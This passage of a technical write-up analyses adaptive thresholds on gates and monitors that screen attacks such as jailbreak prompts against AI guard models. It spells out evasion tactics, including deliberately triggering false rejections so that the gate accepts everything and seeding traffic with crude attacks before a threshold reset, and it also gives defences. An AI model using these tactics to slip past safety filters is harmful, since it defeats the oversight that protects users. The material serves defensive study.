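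A gate's operator could get most of the necessary feedback by reviewing rejected inputs. If attacks are rare, treating every accepted input as clean introduces little error. With a million inputs and an FRR of 1%, the operator would review about 10,000 clean inputs, plus each attack the gate catches.

But a guarantee about the long-run average still allows short periods when the gate lets attacks through. With a target of 1% and γ = 0.005, three false rejections in a row push α_t below zero. The gate then accepts everything, including attacks, until about 97 more clean inputs have passed. An attacker could trigger these false rejections deliberately, for example with the altered pictures that Shi and colleagues used to make guard models block honest users. A smaller γ makes such periods less likely but slows the response to real changes. A fixed upper limit on the threshold would prevent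 them, but the guarantee would no longer hold.

### Attacks in the sample

If an operator resets the threshold on recent traffic without removing the attacks, the gate becomes laxer. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) reports that this kind of contamination often pushes the false alarm rate well below its target and makes real outliers harder to detect. The table extends the earlier example of mislabelled data to larger shares of attacks. It uses the same bell-curve gate, with an AUROC of 0.95 and a target FRR of 1%.

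| Share of attacks in the sample | True FRR | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 50% |
| 1% | 0.6% | 42% |
| 5% | 0.07% | 19% |
| 10% | 0.02% | 10% |

If attacks make up 10% of traffic and the threshold is reset to reject 1% of all traffic, the gate can catch at most a tenth of the attacks, however good the detector is. An attacker could exploit this by sending many crude attacks before a reset and the important one afterwards. Meanwhile, complaints about false rejections would fall, so the gate would seem to be improving.

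The monitor has a similar weakness. Leong recommends updating its reference scores over time so that slow, harmless changes do not cause alarms. But if attacks increase slowly enough, their scores become part of the reference too.

### A steady false rejection rate can hide falling detection

Resetting the threshold can make the gate miss more attacks, even when the clean inputs used to reset it are perfectly labelled. Suppose a gate catches 90% of attacks at an FRR of 1%, and the scores of clean inputs gradually rise while those of attacks stay the same. The table compares a fixed threshold with one that the operator keeps resetting to hold the FRR at 1%.

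| Rise in clean scores, in standard deviations | FRR, fixed threshold | Detection, fixed threshold | FRR, reset threshold | Detection, reset threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% | 1% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 3.4% | 90% | 1% | 78% |
| 1 | 9.2% | 90% | 1% | 61% |
| 2 | 37% | 90% | 1% | 24% |

With a fixed threshold, users complain when false rejections rise, and the operator learns that something is wrong. For this reason, Barbero and colleagues treated Transcendent's rising rejections as a signal to retrain. Regularly resetting the threshold removes that signal, because the false rejection rate stays at 1% while the gate gradually stops working. The same happened in a single step when Tehabsim and colleagues reset the thresholds of jailbreak detectors on real users' prompts.

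The operator can catch a drop in detection by running a set of labelled attacks through the gate before and after every reset and reporting the detection rate separately for each attack family. If detection falls below a minimum chosen in advance, the detector needs retraining or new features, and another reset would only hide the problem. The operator also needs to add new attacks to the set regularly, from incident reports and from people hired to attack the gate, because results on old attacks don't measure how many new ones get through.
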